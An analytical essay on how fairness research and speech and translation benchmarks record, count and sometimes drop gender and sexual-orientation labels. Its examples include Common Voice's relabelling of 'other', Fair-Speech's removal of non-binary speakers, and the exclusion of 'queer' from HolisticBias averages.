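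The collection can't include every conceivable group. The people whom a classifier gets wrong are a group, and its error rate for them is 100%, so no imperfect classifier could pass. Kearns and colleagues therefore include only groups defined by fairly simple rules that use recorded attributes. If nobody recorded who is non-binary, the method can't check how the classifier treats non-binary people. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) argues that, for this sort of reason, fairness research needs new techniques for sexual orientation and gender identity. Some existing methods replace group labels with related information, such as zip code in place of race, but software that guessed people's orientation from such information could out them.

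Subgroup fairness also gives small groups little protection. It multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population and requires the result to stay below a limit. A gap of 40 percentage points for a group that makes up 1% of the population gives 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. A gap of 1 point for a group that makes up half the population gives 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the formula treats the 1-point gap as more serious. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting because nobody can estimate rates reliably for very small groups. That is true, but a researcher who reports only the weighted number will miss large harms to a small minority.

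Multicalibration is a related method for systems that predict probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that it rains on about 80% of the days when it predicts an 80% chance of rain. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) objected in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that calibration over a large group can hide errors within it. In an example from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), a hospital uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. A score of 20% could be right for patients on average while the true risk is 10% for some kinds of patient and 40% for others.

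A multicalibrated predictor is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. The learning procedure finds a group and a range of scores where the predictions are wrong on average, then corrects them. Correcting the scores for trans patients may worsen calibration for non-binary patients, because some people are both, so the procedure repeats until every group is approximately calibrated.

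*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of models at Meta use its version of multicalibration, which makes more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models, it did significantly better than a standard calibration method on 24. Tax and colleagues think earlier versions saw little use in industry partly because engineers had to list the protected groups by hand, found this difficult, and had to revise the list when laws or policies changed. Their method needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for groups where the predictions are off. The tests show that working systems can handle overlapping groups, but they measured the quality of predictions and provide little evidence about queer users, whom the method can find only if some feature identifies them.

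### The cost of small groups

Overlap makes the number of groups grow quickly. Yang and colleagues count the possible groups for yes-or-no attributes. Ten attributes give 20 groups if you take each attribute separately, such as trans people and people who are not trans, and 1,024 if you take every full combination of ten answers. If a group may also ignore some attributes, so that "trans and Black" includes people whatever their other eight answers are, there are 59,049.

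Ten yes-or-no answers give 1,024 possible combinations, and each person fits exactly one. Robin goes into the class for people who are trans, non-binary and so on through the list. An engineer can therefore always use a method that needs exclusive classes, even when the labels overlap. If all the combinations have the same error rate, every broader group made from them has that rate too, but equal rates across the broader groups don't guarantee equal rates across the combinations.

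The trouble is that most of these classes would contain hardly anyone. Suppose a system's true error rate is 10%. The usual 95% margin of error for an estimate from $n$ people is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}$$

For 5,000 people the margin is about 0.8 percentage points. For 50 people it is about 8 points, so an estimate could easily come out at 4% or 16%. With ten people the formula is no longer reliable, and the test would have a 35% chance of finding no errors. A dataset would need 51,200 people to have 50 in each of the 1,024 combinations even if people were spread evenly over them, and real populations are far from even.

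Exclusive labels don't prevent the wide margins of error that come with small groups, though avoiding those margins is often a reason for using few, separate labels. The "other" group in the Common Voice test was tiny even though the form's options were exclusive. Letting people choose several labels can make groups larger. In the invented speech test, the number of speakers recorded as trans rose from 80 to 100 when they could choose more than one label. The margin grows mainly when a researcher wants a separate estimate for each combination of labels.

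According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the amount of data multicalibration needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 20 groups to 1,024 slightly more than doubles the requirement. But halving the permitted error requires about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

But these results again weight each group's error by its size. A group that is 1% of the population could have predictions that are wrong by 20 percentage points and add only 0.002 to the measure. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst error of any group after dividing by the group's size. This shows harms to small groups but brings back the wide margins of error. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) had the same problem with online comments that could mention several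 religions. It first defined the gap by counting all combinations of religions equally, then used a weighted version for its results because some combinations were so rare.

One common response to small groups is to leave them out. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools and lets auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is a strange test, because the precision of an estimate depends on the group's size rather than its share of the data. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, a group of 900 could be excluded, although its margin of error would be only about 2 points if its true rate were 10%. In an audit of 500, a group of ten would meet the threshold, but its estimate would be almost worthless. Auditors could instead publish every estimate with its margin of error, unless a group is so small that the figures might identify someone.

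### Labels that change

None of these formulas requires a label to be permanent. A classifier learns from the labels in the file at the time of training, and a parity gap compares groups defined by the labels in the file. A label has to stay the same during the calculation, but someone can update it afterward and run the calculation again.

How often to ask again depends on the attribute. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Angelina Wang points out that age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and race usually does not change but can depend on context. A database can calculate someone's current age from a date of birth, but not Robin's current gender from an answer given in 2021, so the stored label is best treated as a record of what Robin said then.

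A record that can hold several labels and their history needs one row for each word and each occasion:

| Date | Word | Answer | How the question worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | genderqueer | yes | blank box |
| June 2026 | queer | yes | yes-or-no list |
| June 2026 | trans | yes | yes-or-no list |
| June 2026 | non-binary | yes | yes-or-no list |
| June 2026 | man | no | yes-or-no list |
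| June 2026 | genderqueer | not asked | not on the list |

The table leaves open whether Robin still identifies as genderqueer, whereas a list of ones and zeros would need a 1 or a 0 there. An engineer who trains a classifier on these records should turn only "no" into a 0, and leave "not asked" and "declined to answer" out of the loss.

The right row also depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a 2021 recording came from someone who called themself genderqueer at the time should use the 2021 answer, while a clinic writing to Robin today should use the latest one. The mathematics allows these more detailed records, but some people will not want an organisation to keep the older rows. A trans woman may want an old "man" label corrected as a mistake, and a dated history of her gender could out her to anyone who reads the file. Sheppard and colleagues also worry that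 sorting queer voices into categories in speech data could help someone build software to identify gender or sexuality from a voice.

### Why methods do not carry over between kinds of identity

Many fairness papers define their method for a "protected attribute" and add that this could be race or gender. Wang argues that researchers who developed a method for one kind of identity should explicitly justify using it for another. Her example is a benchmark that collected stereotypes and then applied each one to every group. It turned "Women should not be in the STEM fields" into the same sentence about Asians, who face nearly the opposite stereotype. This created more test items, but many of them no longer measured a real prejudice.

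Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, because the person shares something with both. Counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful, since "non-binary" often means being neither. But it would be correct to count Robin, who uses both words, as trans and non-binary. The software would perform the same operation in all three cases, and an engineer could not tell from the formula which of them are acceptable.

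Kinds of harm differ too. Psychologists have long measured racial prejudice by asking people, among other things, whether they would marry someone from another group, but a straight woman's unwillingness to marry a lesbian does not show prejudice. Misgendering, or referring to someone as the wrong gender, can harm trans people, but a method designed to find racial bias would not test for it. The available data also differs. Researchers can test for some racial and gender bias by changing the name on a job application, but they cannot test for bias against bisexual people this way because no first names are typical of them.

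Wang accepts the use of general methods. A comparison of wages works much the same way for women, disabled people and gay men, and applying it to a neglected group may draw attention to them. Her argument rests on examples, not on a count of how often borrowed methods fail, so it better supports a duty to check each method than a presumption that it will fail.

She also argues that researchers faced with 1,024 groups don't have to test every combination, because the purpose of a study should determine which ones matter. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, she would look at gender, race, age and learning ability, and might leave out sexual orientation. This makes the work manageable, but it relies on someone's judgement about which groups are at risk, and a group may look safe only because nobody has studied it.

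### Necessity and convention

Hobbs's claim that NLP systems require fixed and exclusive categories is mathematically wrong on both counts. Exclusivity is a convention that comes with one-hot labels, softmax and partitions, and engineers have well-tested alternatives to all three. The assumption that the classes cover everyone also comes from softmax, not from classification in general. Labels have to stay fixed during a calculation but can change before the next one. No formula requires discarding data that does not fit. Estimates for small groups are unavoidably uncertain, but researchers choose whether to delete those groups.

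To calculate a rate for a group, someone still has to decide whether each person counts as a member. A person can belong to any number of groups and can leave them later. Someone who refuses all labels can contribute to the overall error rate, but not to the rate for any identity. To find out whether the system treats such people worse, a researcher has to count those who refused as a group.

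## How forms and datasets record gender and sexuality

To put a gender label in a dataset, someone has to write a question, choose the options, store the answers and decide which groups to publish. Robin's answer can change or disappear at any of these steps, and the finished dataset seldom shows at which step this happened. Speech datasets are a useful example because engineers need speakers' gender to check whether speech recognition works equally well across genders.

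### An audit of eight speech datasets

Sheppard and colleagues audited six general English speech datasets. They chose two for the diversity of their speakers, two because researchers had already used them to test for fairness, and two because Meta had built them for that purpose. For comparison, they added two small collections that researchers made with queer speakers. The last column shows the share of speakers whom Sheppard and colleagues counted as queer.

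| Dataset | Speakers | Gender labels | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations V2 | about 5,567 | cis man, cis woman, trans man, trans woman, non-binary | 1.44% |
| Common Voice 22 | 94,911 | male/masculine, female/feminine, transgender, non-binary | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | speakers' own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | male, female | 0% |
| Fair-Speech | 593 | male, female | 0% |
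| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | male, female | 0% |
| Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech | 14 | speakers' own words | 100% |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | speakers' own words | 45% |

Sheppard and colleagues conclude that the general datasets have too few queer speakers to measure differences in performance reliably. That is clearly true of Edinburgh Accents, where 0.82% is one person. In Casual Conversations V2, 1.44% is about 80 people, which is close to the 1.6% of American adults who were trans or non-binary in a 2022 Pew Research Center survey. A dataset can match the population and still have too few people to estimate separate error rates for trans men, trans women and non-binary speakers.

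The percentages cover only gender, because speech datasets rarely record sexual orientation. A dataset made up entirely of cisgender gay men would therefore be counted as 0% queer. The 0% figures for L2-ARCTIC and English Dialects are also uninformative, because those datasets' only labels are "male" and "female". The figures would be the same even if half the women were trans.

Of the eight projects, only Edinburgh Accents and the two queer-specific collections reported an ethics review. Both queer-specific projects recruited through social media, and one also used word of mouth, while most of the general datasets relied on crowdsourcing. Sheppard and colleagues argue that open calls can miss small or stigmatised groups no matter how many people respond. Their main example is Common Voice, which has 778 times as many speakers as Edinburgh Accents but no queer speakers by their count.

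Eight datasets are a small sample, but *Beyond the binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2025) also remarked on how little work the wider field had done on gender. It reviewed 107 papers on speech and sex or gender from a major speech conference between 2013 and 2023.

### Why "transgender" is not an alternative to "male" and "female"

Common Voice lists "transgender" beside "male/masculine" and "female/feminine", as if a speaker could be only one of the three. But "transgender" does not specify someone's gender as the other two labels do. A trans man is a man, so both "male/masculine" and "transgender" describe him. If he picks "male/masculine", he will be left out of a test of how well software works for trans people, and if he picks "transgender", he will be left out of a test for men. Sheppard and colleagues add that the layout could imply that trans men are not men.

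Putting all trans people in a single "transgender" group also causes engineering problems, because the group can contain very different voices. Testosterone usually deepens a trans man's voice, but oestrogen does not raise a trans woman's, and some trans people take no hormones. The group's average error rate could therefore hide a much higher rate for trans women.

Mozilla's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice* says that the gender tags are not mutually exclusive, but it still asks people to choose the one that feels right. It also calls the field "Sex or Gender" while explaining that sex and gender are different. One trans woman might answer about her body and another about her identity, and nobody using the data could tell which each had meant.

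Casual Conversations V2 handles this better, because the label "trans man" records both that someone is trans and that he is a man. Robin, who is trans and non-binary, still has to leave one out. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a Google collection of people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations and includes a survey that avoids this problem. Respondents can choose more than one gender and then say separately whether they are transgender, so Robin could tick "nonbinary" and answer yes to the second question.

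### The speakers missing from Fair-Speech

Meta created Fair-Speech so that engineers could find out whether speech recognition works worse for some groups. Sheppard and colleagues describe it in one place as strictly binary and in another as having let speakers identify as non-binary. The descriptions seem to conflict, but they refer to different stages. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, the paper that introduced the dataset, say that some participants identified as non-binary. The team left them out because they had made too few recordings, "to not show skewed results". (The audit quotes this sentence but attributes it to an earlier paper on a different Meta dataset.)

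All 593 speakers in the published dataset are listed as female (321) or male (272), so the team seems to have removed the non-binary speakers altogether rather than keep their recordings and leave the gender field blank. Those recordings therefore can't be used in comparisons by age, ethnicity or income either. The paper does not report how many people this affected.

Including the non-binary speakers seems unlikely to have skewed the other results, because a few people in a separate group do not change the error rate for women or for men. Only the estimate for non-binary speakers would have been unreliable, and Veliche and colleagues already had a way of showing that. They kept 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and calculated a range for how they compared with white speakers. The white speakers' error rate was somewhere between 0.61 and 1.25 times theirs. Because the range is reported,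 readers can see that it is too wide to tell which group the software worked better for.

The team also dropped speakers aged 66 and over because there were too few of them, but dropping small groups can remove the people who matter most to a fairness test. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that Fair-Speech lacks children and old adults, the two age groups whose voices give the best reason to expect different error rates.

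### How Common Voice lost its "other" speakers

Sheppard and colleagues found no trans or non-binary speakers in version 22 of Common Voice, but they also cite a study of version 16 in which some speakers had the gender label "other". In that study, *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested two speech recognition models on these speakers in five languages. The audit reports 8 to 86 speakers per language, but those numbers are counts of recordings. Counting only the validation and test sets, there were 119 speakers: 8 in Catalan, 17 in German, 19 in French, 33 in English and 42 in Spanish.

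These labels disappeared because the form changed. Until early 2024, Common Voice offered "male", "female" and "other". Mozilla then introduced the current options and converted the old answers. "Female" became "Female/Feminine" and "male" became "Male/Masculine", but "other" became "No Information".

Mozilla reasonably did not want to assume why people had chosen "other". Some may have been non-binary or intersex, and others may just have wanted to keep their gender private, so relabelling them all as non-binary would have been a guess. But they had all passed over "male" and "female", and the conversion deleted that information. Anyone who wanted a gender label again had to return to their profile and choose one. Mozilla could have kept "other" as a response to the earlier question.

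The reset affected many recordings. In September 2022, about 2% of the English recordings, or roughly 43,000, had the label "other", according to release statistics from Common Voice (2022). Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the datasheet for the March 2026 English release, lists only 557 recordings, or about 0.02%, under "transgender" or "non-binary". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since "other" was a vaguer option, but most of the difference probably comes from the reset.

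The 557 recordings came from 11 speakers labelled "transgender" and 17 labelled "non-binary". These may be slightly fewer than 28 people, because Common Voice stores a gender with each recording and someone who edits their profile can appear under two labels. The datasheet's gender table adds up to 102,008 speakers, although the dataset has only 99,724.

This casts doubt on the audit's count of zero for version 22. Perhaps nobody had chosen either label yet, or Sheppard and colleagues may have relied on published statistics that round small groups down to zero. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, for example, gives gender in whole percentages and lists only "male", "female" and "undefined". It has about 2.5 million recordings, so a group would need about 12,700 of them to round up to 1%. Even the newer datasheet shows "0.0%" beside its 28 speakers. Counting the labels on the individual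 recordings in version 22 would show whether anyone had chosen either label.

Common Voice is therefore weak evidence that open calls fail to attract queer people. Some may have taken part and lost their label in the reset. In the 2026 release, 78% of English speakers have no recorded gender for at least some of their recordings. Stigma may well keep people from taking part or from answering, but comparing one labelled speaker in Edinburgh Accents with none in Common Voice can't show which.

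### Why answers are missing

*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* describes sexual orientation and gender identity as frequently "missing, unknown or fundamentally unmeasurable", which are three different problems. Orientation is missing from Common Voice because nobody asks about it, and a new question would at least let people answer. It is unknown when someone has told nobody or has not worked it out yet. It may be unmeasurable for someone who rejects every category, in which case a longer list of options will not help.

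Blank answers can make a dataset misleading when the people who leave them differ from those who respond, as they often do. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) examines the Pashto part of Common Voice, where 42% of recordings have no gender label. Most of the labelled recordings come from women. The researchers listened to a random 300 of the unlabelled ones and thought many sounded male. If those speakers are men, the labels make women look more dominant in the dataset than they are. But a voice is not a reliable guide to gender, and the researchers present the exercise only as an illustration.

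Trans people may have more reason than others to leave the field blank, because answering could expose them to harassment or worse. If they do leave it blank, Common Voice has more trans and non-binary speakers than the 28 who are labelled, and nobody can say how many more. The 28 may also differ from those who left the field blank, perhaps by living in safer places or having been out for longer.

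### Guessing identity from names, faces, pronouns and voices

When a dataset has no gender label for someone, software can guess one from their first name. It usually returns "male" or "female" with a probability. For "Robin", a name for both men and women, it might return 50% for each, but it can't return "non-binary" unless that is one of its options. Parents also choose most names before their children can tell them anything about their gender.

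Pronouns are better evidence, since people usually choose their own, but they show how to refer to someone, which is not the same as how that person identifies. *Rebuilding Trust*, the statement from Queer in AI, lists its authors with their pronouns, which include "she/any" and "elle/they". A reader could easily use these correctly and still be wrong about the person's gender. Pronouns are even weaker evidence of sexual orientation.

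Software that guesses sexual orientation from faces has caused the most alarm. In 2017, Stanford researchers reported high accuracy for one such model, trained on 35,326 facial images. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* notes that critics found serious flaws in the study's methods and concepts. Its main objection is that accurate software would be more dangerous, because governments that punish homosexuality could use it to find gay people. Even where that is unlikely, the software can reveal people's orientation without their consent.

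Software that guesses whether people belong to a small group can also mislabel many people outside it, even when it is usually right. If 100 people in a dataset of 10,000 are trans, and the software is right about 95% of trans people and 95% of everyone else, it will correctly label 95 people as trans. It will also label 495 of the other 9,900 as trans, so about 84% of the people it labels trans will not be. An engineer who used these labels to calculate an error rate for trans speakers would be using data mostly from people who are not trans.

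*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. The developers generated artificial conversations with male and female users, and tried to do the same for non-binary users. But they found that the model they were using, Llama 2, confused non-binary gender with sexuality and portrayed it in a "potentially inaccurate and offensive" way. They therefore included only two genders, which kept the stereotype out of the data but left the tool without examples of non-binary users to learn from.

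*Rebuilding Trust* recommends that developers leave gender out unless they need it for a specific purpose that users have agreed to. In that case, developers should rely on how people identify themselves and let them change or delete their data. Without gender labels, a team can't check whether its software works worse for trans people, but a fairness test could be one of the purposes that users agree to.

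*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* is less consistent. It warns against inferring identity, but also suggests that fairness methods could use related information in place of labels, which carries the same risk of outing people. It also suggests requiring software to treat similar people similarly, whatever groups they belong to. This avoids the risk because nobody has to find out who is gay, but someone must decide which people count as similar, which is difficult.

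Speech datasets raise the same issue, since volunteers may deliberately leave their gender unstated. In a thread on Mozilla's forum called *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, someone proposed using software to label the gender of Common Voice speakers. A reply pointed out that contributors decide how much to disclose, and that some choose "prefer not to say". Guessing their gender would override that choice. As Veliche and colleagues explain, the user agreement for the Fair-Speech dataset sensibly lets engineers compare a model's performance across speakers' own labels. It forbids them from building a model that predicts those labels, though it can't physically prevent them from doing so.

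### When to leave out a small group

Results for very small groups can be misleading. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested four models on the original Casual Conversations dataset. Of its 573 hours of speech, only 0.2 hours (about 12 minutes) came from speakers whose gender was recorded as "other". The best model had a word error rate of 21.6% for these speakers, compared with 7.5% for women and 9.9% for men. But 12 minutes of speech might come from one or two people, and a single bad microphone could explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues published the figure but calculated the gender gap only between women and men.

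The study of Common Voice's "other" speakers by Attanasio and colleagues has a similar weakness. In seven of its ten comparisons, the error rate was higher for "other" speakers than for men, by up to 53%. In the remaining three there was no difference or a small one in favour of the "other" speakers. Sheppard and colleagues nevertheless summarise the study as finding that every model did significantly worse for this group. The 53% figure is for Catalan and is based on eight recordings. The significance test compares averages from 1,000 random subsamples of the recordings, and drawing more subsamples makes a difference look more certain without adding any speakers. Attanasio and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

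*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) surveyed people who use devices that speak for them, including eight non-binary people and 45 men and women. On a five-point scale, the non-binary respondents rated nearly every aspect of their device's voice about one point lower than the men and women did, and most of the differences were statistically significant. As a reason, they pointed to commercial voice libraries, which divide voices into male and female. Some had settled for a child's voice as the closest thing to a neutral one. Eight people are too few to measure the gap precisely, but without them the researchers would have missed both the gap and a likely cause.

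Keeping a small group as its own category can take little effort. *CASPER* (2025), which introduces a dataset of spontaneous speech, gives three non-binary speakers out of 208 their own row in a table. A small percentage may also represent a usable number of people. In *VAANI* (2026), an Indian speech project, only 0.04% of speakers identified their gender as "other", but that is about 63 of 158,441 speakers, more than three times the number of Middle Eastern or North African speakers in Fair-Speech.

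Privacy is a stronger reason to leave information out. Common Voice publishes an age band, a gender and often an accent with each recording. Among 11 transgender speakers, only one might be in their sixties and have a Welsh accent. A friend or colleague might recognise the voice even without those details. Mozilla forbids users from identifying speakers, but anyone can download the data. Mozilla kept the old "male", "female" and "other" options partly because gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence in many of the places where it collects recordings.

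A team can usually protect people's privacy without deleting their recordings. It can remove the gender label from the public file, use the label privately to test the software, and publish the error rate with its margin of error. It can also restrict who gets the data. The researcher who runs the Mid-Atlantic collection, for instance, meets people who request it and discusses their plans before releasing anything. When a group has only one member, like the queer speaker in Edinburgh Accents, even an error rate is information about that person, and the team should ask that person before publishing it.

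## Why one bias benchmark excluded the word queer as an outlier

Hobbs gives one direct example of queer identities being discarded, a footnote in *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, a Meta paper on machine translation by Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023). They left the word "queer" out of a set of averages because it belonged to two demographic axes, the headings under which their benchmark groups identity words. Readers can work out most of what happened to the word from the numbers in the paper, and the exclusion was narrower than the footnote suggests when quoted alone.

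### How HolisticBias builds its sentences

The 2023 benchmark extends an English one called HolisticBias, which Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) introduced in *I'm sorry to hear that*. HolisticBias has 594 descriptors on 13 axes, including ability, age, religion, "gender and sex" and "sexual orientation". Software inserts each descriptor and a noun, such as "parent", into 26 sentence templates. This produces about 460,000 sentences, such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." Researchers give these sentences to a language model and check whether it treats some descriptors differently. The paper's title comes from a Meta chatbot's reply to a user who mentioned being an autistic dad.

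Smith and colleagues brainstormed the first descriptors, used software to find related words, and then asked more than two dozen people, including members of LGBTQ+ communities, for corrections and additions. They criticised earlier word lists for presenting one classification of people as "objective and immutable", and invited the public to propose changes to their own list. They left out outright slurs but kept "queer".

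The benchmark lists "queer" under both "gender and sex" and "sexual orientation". It also lists "blue-collar" and "white-collar" under both "characteristics" and "cultural", and "glasses-wearing" under both "ability" and "body type". Other words that could fit two headings appear under only one, such as "butch" under "gender and sex" and "Jewish" under "religion".

HolisticBias lists "lesbian" under "sexual orientation" and combines it only with female nouns. It therefore has no sentence about a "lesbian parent", and none that could describe a non-binary lesbian without calling them a woman. Each sentence also has only one descriptor, so none can describe Robin as both queer and non-binary. Smith and colleagues suggest adding pairs of descriptors in future, such as "queer person of color".

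The benchmark's paper gives results for each axis, even though some words are listed twice. One measure is how much the tone of a chatbot's replies varied between descriptors. For the larger version of the chatbot, this variation was 7.47 for "gender and sex" and 7.48 for "sexual orientation".

### The row with one word

For the multilingual version, Costa-jussà and colleagues chose 118 of the descriptors. They picked 44 because these had led to the most toxic translations in an earlier test of Meta's translation model, NLLB, 45 because their translations had been unreliable, and 29 at random. The three templates were "I have friends who are [descriptor] people", "I'm a [descriptor] person" and "What do you think about [descriptor] children?" After the team removed combinations it considered nonsensical, 325 English sentences were left. Professional linguists translated these into 50 languages,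 often with separate masculine and feminine versions, which made 20,459 sentences.

The paper refers to 13 axes, but its table of descriptors has only 11, because no political words or invented nonsense words made the selection. It also has one extra row:

| Axis | Descriptors |
|---|---|
| Gender and sex | trans, trans femme, trans masc, transsexual, agender, genderfluid, genderqueer, gender non-conforming, androgynous, intersex, hermaphrodite, cisgender |
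| Gender and sex and Sexual orientation | queer |
| Sexual orientation | asexual, bisexual, demisexual, gay, heterosexual, pansexual, polyamorous |

Costa-jussà and colleagues then had NLLB translate the English sentences and compared its output with the human translations. They used spBLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the two translations share more wording. The average score by axis was highest for "sexual orientation" (37.4) and lowest for "cultural" (24.8), with "gender and sex" at 29.6. In the footnote to these averages, the team says it excluded "queer" as "an outlier" because the word is on both the gender axis and the orientation axis.

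### Whether "queer" was an outlier

The footnote's reason for excluding "queer" is unrelated to the word's score. Researchers sometimes remove a statistical outlier, a value far from the others, because it may be a mistake or may distort an average. But the team kept the descriptors with the most extreme scores, "barrel-chested" (17.2) and "55-year-old" (50.0), in the averages.

The paper does not give a score for "queer", but its published averages allow an estimate. The averages for the 11 axes are based on 48,288 measurements, while the averages for the templates are based on 48,738. The difference is 450, exactly the number of measurements for one descriptor that appears in all three templates, so the team almost certainly scored "queer" and included it in the template averages. Subtracting one set of totals from the other gives "queer" a score of roughly 30. This could be wrong by as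 much as ten points because the published averages are rounded, but "queer" is also missing from the paper's lists of the ten highest and ten lowest descriptors, so its score was probably unremarkable.

All 12 gender words appear in all three templates, but the seven orientation words appear in only two, not in the one about children. The team treated "queer" like a gender word here, so the benchmark includes questions about what the listener thinks of "queer children" and "transsexual children", but not "gay children" or "heterosexual children". Perhaps the team left out the orientation words to avoid sentences that seemed to sexualise children.

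This also makes the axis averages harder to compare. Sentences about children had the lowest average score of the three templates, 28.7, compared with 29.4 for "I'm a [descriptor] person" and 33.3 for sentences about friends. Leaving out the sentences about children probably raised the "sexual orientation" average by about a point. That is a small part of its lead over "gender and sex", but it may be as large as the effect of leaving out "queer".

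### Ways to include a word with two axes

Suppose the 12 gender words have an average score of 28, the seven orientation words have an average of 30, and "queer" has a score of 22. These numbers are invented. If an axis has $n$ words with an average of $m$, adding a word with score $s$ and weight $w$ gives a new average of

$$\frac{nm + ws}{n + w}$$

To count "queer" fully on both axes, set $w$ to 1. The gender average becomes (12 × 28 + 22) / 13, or about 27.5, and the orientation average becomes (7 × 30 + 22) / 8, or 29.0. The orientation average falls further because it has fewer words. With half weight on each axis, $w$ is 0.5 and both averages fall by less. The last column combines the words from every row into one average:

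| Treatment of "queer" | Gender and sex | Sexual orientation | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 28.0 | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| Counted on both axes | 27.5 | 29.0 | 28.1 |
| Half weight on each axis | 27.8 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Separate row, with a score of 22 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 28.4 |

Counting "queer" on both axes makes sense if each average should describe every word that belongs on its axis. It causes a problem only when someone combines the axes, because "queer" then counts twice and the overall average is too low. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the overall average directly from the 20 words.

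Giving "queer" half weight automatically produces the right overall average, but the weight is hard to interpret. "Queer" is not half as relevant to gender as "agender" is, and for someone who uses it only for their orientation, it isn't about gender at all.

A separate row is the simplest option, and the only one of the four in the table that shows readers that the software translated "queer" much worse than the other words. One word in three templates is little evidence about how software treats queer people in general, but that is a reason to describe the result cautiously rather than omit it. Costa-jussà and colleagues had already given "queer" its own row in their table of descriptors, so they could have done the same in their table of results.

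Excluding "queer" may have slightly affected the paper's real results. If "queer" did score 30, counting it on both axes would have left "gender and sex" at 29.6 and lowered "sexual orientation" from 37.4 to between 36.1 and 36.5, depending on whether every word or every sentence had equal weight. The average for "age" was 36.5, so "sexual orientation" might no longer have ranked first, though nothing important in the paper depends on that ranking.

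### Other words and genders the benchmark leaves out

"Queer" was at least in the dataset, whereas Costa-jussà and colleagues removed many other descriptors before the linguists started work. Some were specific to the United States, such as "Cuban-American", or always insulting, such as "trailer trash". Others duplicated another term or concerned only beauty or ugliness. They also removed "relatively rare" words, such as "affianced". That rule could exclude identity words for small groups, although "demisexual" and "agender" were kept.

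The 118 descriptors do not include "lesbian", "non-binary", "transgender" or "straight". "Lesbian" could not have been included under the original rule about nouns, because the three templates use only "people", "person" and "children". This seems a more serious gap than the one in the footnote, because anyone with the dataset can calculate a score for "queer", but it has no sentences with "lesbian" to score.

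The paper mainly compares masculine and feminine translations. In Spanish, "I'm a homemaker" can be "Soy amo de casa" for a man or "Soy ama de casa" for a woman, and NLLB produced the feminine form, which fits the stereotype. It produced masculine forms more often. Across the languages tested, its translations from English scored about 8 points higher against masculine human translations than against feminine ones.

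The linguists had also written neutral or generic translations for some sentences. The team used these only where a masculine or feminine version was missing, and left comparisons with them for later work. It also dropped 24 of the 50 languages from this analysis because each had fewer than 100 masculine translations.

These decisions were partly practical, since comparing masculine and feminine forms requires languages that have both. But they limit what the benchmark can show about non-binary people. Some Spanish speakers avoid both genders by using an ending such as "-e", and software that gets this right receives no credit when the only references are masculine and feminine. Adding "queer" back to the averages would not remove this limitation, which also applies to every score for "agender" and "genderqueer".

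Grammatical gender also complicates the comparison, because it is not the same as a person's gender. In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) note that "I am a wealthy person" becomes "Soy una persona rica" in Spanish whatever the speaker's gender, because the noun "persona" is always feminine. The 2023 analysis could wrongly count that as a choice of the feminine. For their own gender comparison, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues kept only sentences with the nouns "kid" and "veteran", which allowed both masculine and feminine translations. They still had no separate test for people who use neither form.

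### How much one footnote can prove

The footnote Hobbs quotes is good evidence that researchers sometimes discard a word because it does not fit exclusive classes. The team gave the overlap as its reason for excluding "queer", and it understood the word correctly. If it had put "queer" under "sexual orientation" alone, as *PRIDE* (2025) does, the word would have stayed in the averages.

The word's listing under both axes is poor evidence that it had to be excluded. Smith and colleagues had already listed it under both in 2022, and Tan and colleagues did the same in their 2024 version, which has about 6 million sentences in eight languages. One of the 2024 example sentences asks how the listener feels about "queer boys", and its Indonesian translation keeps the English word. Tan and colleagues published results for each axis and did not mention leaving "queer" out. Several of them, including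 Costa-jussà, had also worked on the 2023 version. Another benchmark, *WinoQueer* (2023), treats "queer" as a broader term that covers both sexuality and gender.

In the 2024 project, translators received each descriptor with its axis and a note on the intended meaning, because a word such as "Caucasian" can refer to white people or to people from the Caucasus. A benchmark might therefore need axes to help translators choose the right meaning, but this works just as well when a word has two axes.

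It is also unclear from the footnote whether the problem was specific to queer identity. "Queer" was the only one of the 118 selected descriptors with two axes. The others with two axes, "blue-collar", "white-collar" and "glasses-wearing", were not selected. The team's reason for excluding "queer" would have applied equally to "blue-collar". If the team would have excluded that too, Hobbs found a general weakness in how the benchmark handles overlapping axes. This weakness might still affect queer people more than others, because so many of their identity words combine gender and orientation.

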